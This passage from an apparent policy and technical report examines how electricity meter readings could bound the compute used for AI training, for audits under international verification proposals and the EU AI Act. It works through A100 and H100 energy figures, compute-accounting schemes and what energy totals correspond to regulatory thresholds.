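The last condition excludes the lowest overhead reading, which came from a cold chip with no program loaded. With a program and its data in memory, the chip drew at least 73.4 W. This reduces the uncertainty in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W and β from 0.071 to 0.059.

Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. If a trusted sensor measured it on site, β would fall to 0.030. The same measurement would help much less at the top of the table, where most of the uncertainty comes from the energy per operation.

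### How far the A100 result extends

All the measured values come from a single chip model. The formula applies to other chips, but an auditor would have to measure the energy per operation, overhead and peak speeds of each chip model. Newer chips may have a higher β because they offer more number formats. Blackwell chips are about four times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, so γ would be 4 instead of 2. With everything else unchanged, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to 1.56. If FP4 operations also use less energy than INT8 operations on an A100, the worst case would be higher still.

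The energy readings came from the A100's own sensor rather than an external meter. NVIDIA doesn't publish an accuracy for this sensor's energy counter, so the researchers used the 5% figure that NVIDIA once gave for power readings on much older chips. They applied this figure to the overhead range but not to the energy per operation. A constant percentage error would largely cancel in the ratio of r_high − r_low to r_extra, because the same sensor model measured both.

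The untested voltage factor could matter more. A wider voltage range would increase the gap between r_high and r_low and could also lower r_extra. Both changes would raise the energy limit, so even 1.16 may be too low for a chip whose clock speed the auditor doesn't know.

Kimpson and colleagues don't calculate β for a whole facility. Each chip has its own capacity limit, and the total depends on how the operator distributes the declared work among chips and number formats. A meter outside the server would also add uncertainty about fans, power supplies and cooling. In the air-cooled H100 server described earlier, the components outside the GPUs drew 2.1 to 2.8 kW depending on the workload. That difference is almost 90 W per chip, about twice the A100's overhead uncertainty.

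The analysis also uses only the total energy over a period. Real chips can't change speed and power arbitrarily, so a detailed record of power over time could rule out some possibilities. The researchers expect this to narrow the range but haven't calculated by how much.

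## What verification proposals and laws would ask of an energy bound

On an A100, one power reading can be consistent with anything from the declared computation to several times as much. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to show. Researchers who study international AI agreements have proposed several uses for electricity readings, usually with other evidence. European law already requires developers to record the energy and the number of operations used to develop a model.

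### Proposals for verifying international agreements

In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, an inspector estimates all the computation at a site and checks that the operator's declared work explains nearly all of it. They have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months. In one version, the inspector estimates the total from power:

N = ∫ P(t) × η(M(t)) dt

N is the number of hardware operations over the period, P(t) is the chips' power at time t, and η is their efficiency in operations per joule. M(t) stands for the measurements the inspector would use to infer η.

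To find η, the inspector could assume that the operator runs the chips as fast as power and temperature limits allow, then estimate the remaining unknowns by testing similar chips. This assumption can be wrong for honest operators, who may give up some throughput to answer users sooner.

An inspector who doesn't know what kind of work a chip did gets a "menu of options", with one total for a certain kind of training and another for serving users. The operator then has to produce the results of one option. Baker and colleagues describe how an operator could exploit this. Suppose one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first server did A and the second did B, for 100 operations each, when they actually did the reverse, for 200 each. This hides half of the work. The inspector could counter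 this by rejecting any claim in which swapping the jobs would have produced more of both.

Measuring each chip's power might require redesigned servers with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Another version uses electricity meters only to count the hours that chips were active, so it needs no figure for operations per joule. The inspector calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

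chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The assumed MFU has to be high, or an unusually efficient operator could hide extra work, but a high value also leads to false alarms. At an assumed 50% MFU, pretraining Olmo 3's 32B model would account for only about 650,000 of its 1.05 million chip-hours. The other 400,000 would be enough for another 7×10^23 FLOP, although the developer had nothing to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming an MFU that operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it.

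The best argument for Baker and colleagues' approach is that it doesn't rely on power readings alone. External sensors are one of six layers of verification, which also include network monitoring and whistleblower programs, and inspectors could fit some sensors to existing chips. However, nobody has yet built suitable sensors or a reliable way to predict a job's MFU and power, both of which Baker and colleagues list as open problems.

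Scher and Thiergart start from the maximum computation the chips could have performed. The operator keeps a registry of its jobs, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by rerunning parts of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator must then show that too little unverified chip time remains for a prohibited run.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a site has 50,000 H100s. At full BF16 speed, the chips could do 3.8×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the inspectors would have to verify 74% of the chip time. If the chips could have used FP8, this would rise to 87%. A meter reading would help if the site had run far below capacity. At 1,250 W per chip, the site would use about 135 GWh at full load. If the meter showed only 40 GWh, the chips could have done about 2×10^26 FLOP at their rated BF16 efficiency, and the inspectors would have to verify about half of the work.

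Scher and Thiergart are most confident about using power readings to confirm that a site is shut down, which they think inspectors could do within a year. A data center without power can't train anything, so inspectors wouldn't need to convert the readings into operations.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods of governing AI by how close they are to use. Power monitoring gets the highest rating, "currently deployable", but only for coarse detection. The case for it is that large sites already have meters. Using it to identify AI work specifically gets the next rating down, because that also requires other signals. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

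One of Ansari's examples also shows how coarse the method is. He describes BLOOM's training, which used about 3,600 kWh a day, as having a distinctive profile. That averages only 150 kW, or 2.5% of what a typical utility feeder carries.

### What the AI Act makes developers document

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document how they trained them. Annex XI, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used.

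The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice sets out who can see these figures.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not provided |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Not provided |
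| Training energy | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not provided |

Even the authorities see the figures only if the AI Office requests them, and must keep them confidential. The provider has to describe on the form how it measured or estimated the energy, but the form doesn't specify whether the figure should cover the chips, the servers or the whole building. With the worked example's overheads, the energy figure for the same run would be 2.1 times as high if measured at the meter rather than at the chips. The form also has no field for number format.

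A provider can enter "N/A" for energy if a cloud or hardware company doesn't supply the information needed to estimate it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has criticized the AI Act's code of practice for lacking enforceable energy requirements, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left Annex XI and the documentation duty in Article 53 unchanged. The European Commission also keeps its power to specify how providers measure compute and energy, which is meant to make their documentation "comparable and verifiable" (myctrl.tools, *Article 53.5*). It was still working on this in 2026. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation for a study that will contribute to a measurement framework, and Enlit World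 reports that one of the consultation's main questions was whether the necessary data are available.

An estimate of training compute from a utility bill would rarely meet the European Commission's 30% tolerance. In distillation, a new model learns from an existing parent model. The Commission's guidance excludes the compute used to train the parent, so an auditor would have to leave out the electricity used for that training.

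### Nobody has to compare the two figures

Neither Annex XI nor the form requires anyone to compare energy with compute. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the Commission will evaluate models and conduct proceedings. The kinds of access it lists include source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, but not electricity records. The Commission's general power to request information might cover those records.

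The comparison would take the AI Office a few minutes. The form's sample entries, which only illustrate rounding and don't describe a real model, show the kind of error it could catch. They list 2.4×10^25 FLOP of compute and 100 MWh of energy, which would mean 6.7×10^13 FLOP per joule, or 47 times the H100's rated BF16 efficiency. A developer who confused MWh with GWh would produce a similar mismatch.

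The AI Office could also use the chip-days to check the compute and energy figures. Dividing compute by chip-days gives the average speed of a chip, and dividing energy by chip-days gives its average power. If a provider's figures implied that its H100s averaged 150 W each, for example, it would probably have left something out. But if the provider calculated energy by multiplying chip-days by rated power, the power check would only return the rated power.

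### How much energy 10^26 FLOP takes

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to very different amounts of energy, depending on how efficient the run was. For H100s in BF16, two useful reference points are the chips' rated efficiency and the ordinary efficiency in the worked example:

- At the rated peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 700 W, the chips need 7.1×10^13 J, or about 20 GWh.
- At 40% MFU and 600 W, with a power ratio of 1.74 and a PUE of 1.2, the site needs 3.2×10^14 J, or about 88 GWh at the meter.

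If the meter shows less than 20 GWh, a BF16 run on H100s almost certainly didn't reach the threshold. To reach it, every chip would have had to run at full speed, with no electricity going to cooling or the rest of the server. In the A100 tests, chips could beat their rated efficiency, but mainly with data that take unusually little energy to process. Other equipment also uses part of the 20 GWh, which leaves some margin. With the lowest power ratio in the worked example, 1.4, only about 14 GWh would reach the chips.

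If a data center used more than 88 GWh and all of it went to one training run, that run may have reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It could still have fallen short, because at the efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining, reaching the threshold would take about 125 GWh.

A meter reading between 20 and 88 GWh isn't enough to determine whether a training run reached the threshold. With about 39 GWh, a very efficient BF16 run could reach it, while an ordinary one would fall short.

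Faster number formats and newer chips lower both figures. The table uses the speeds reached in tests on Blackwell chips, an assumed rating of 1,000 W for those chips, and the same utilization and overheads in every row.

| Chip and format | At the chips, peak efficiency | At the meter, ordinary efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 20 GWh | 88 GWh |
| H100, FP8 | 10 GWh | 44 GWh |
| Blackwell, FP16 | 14 GWh | 64 GWh |
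| Blackwell, FP8 | 7 GWh | 32 GWh |
| Blackwell, FP4 | 4 GWh | 16 GWh |

The right-hand column probably exaggerates the benefit of low precision. With the 26% speedup the Apertus team got from FP8, an ordinary H100 run would need 70 GWh instead of the 44 shown there. But an auditor who wants to rule out a run should use the left-hand column. A site that used 15 GWh would pass on the H100's BF16 figure and fail on Blackwell's FP8 figure, so the auditor has to know which chips the site has.

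### Screening sites, checking declarations and proving breaches

Screening means deciding which sites are too small to need further attention. It requires only a ceiling on each site's compute. The ceiling can be several times too high, since that only leads to some unnecessary inspections, but it must not be too low. The median data center in the EU's reports used 5.4 GWh of IT energy in a year. With the 20 GWh cutoff for H100s in BF16, an auditor could exclude more than half of the sites from a search for runs of 10^26 FLOP. The median site could not be excluded with the 4 GWh cutoff for FP4, or under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for which even the H100 cutoff is 2 GWh.

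If a developer split a run at the 20 GWh cutoff evenly among 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's example, each site would use less than 0.9 GWh for the run.

To check a declaration, an auditor needs both a lower and an upper bound on compute, and the distance between them determines how large an error the auditor can notice. Suppose a developer trained one model on H100s in BF16 at a site that did nothing else and used 88 GWh. With MFU between 20% and 50%, the energy is consistent with 3.4×10^25 to 2.2×10^26 FLOP. Declarations of 5×10^25 and 9×10^25, the latter just under California's threshold, would both fall within this range, so the auditor would have no reason to question either on energy grounds. A declaration of 2×10^25 would fall below the range, and the auditor could ask why the run used so much electricity.

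An energy bound could test a declaration to within 30% only if the top of its range were no more than about 1.9 times the bottom. An estimator accurate to 10% and calibrated at the racks would meet that standard even with an uncertain PUE, but only if the operator wasn't trying to distort the estimate.

Proving a breach is much harder, because the whole range of estimates has to be above the limit. If a run exceeded the limit by 30%, the auditor's lower bound could be no more than 23% below the true figure to prove it. Energy use alone doesn't provide such a bound, so the auditor also needs evidence of what the chips were doing. For an H100 run with 20% MFU and high overheads, the auditor would have to attribute about 260 GWh to the run to conclude that it had passed 10^26 FLOP. If the site's meter showed 300 GWh, the auditor would need job records attributing at least 87% of it to that run.
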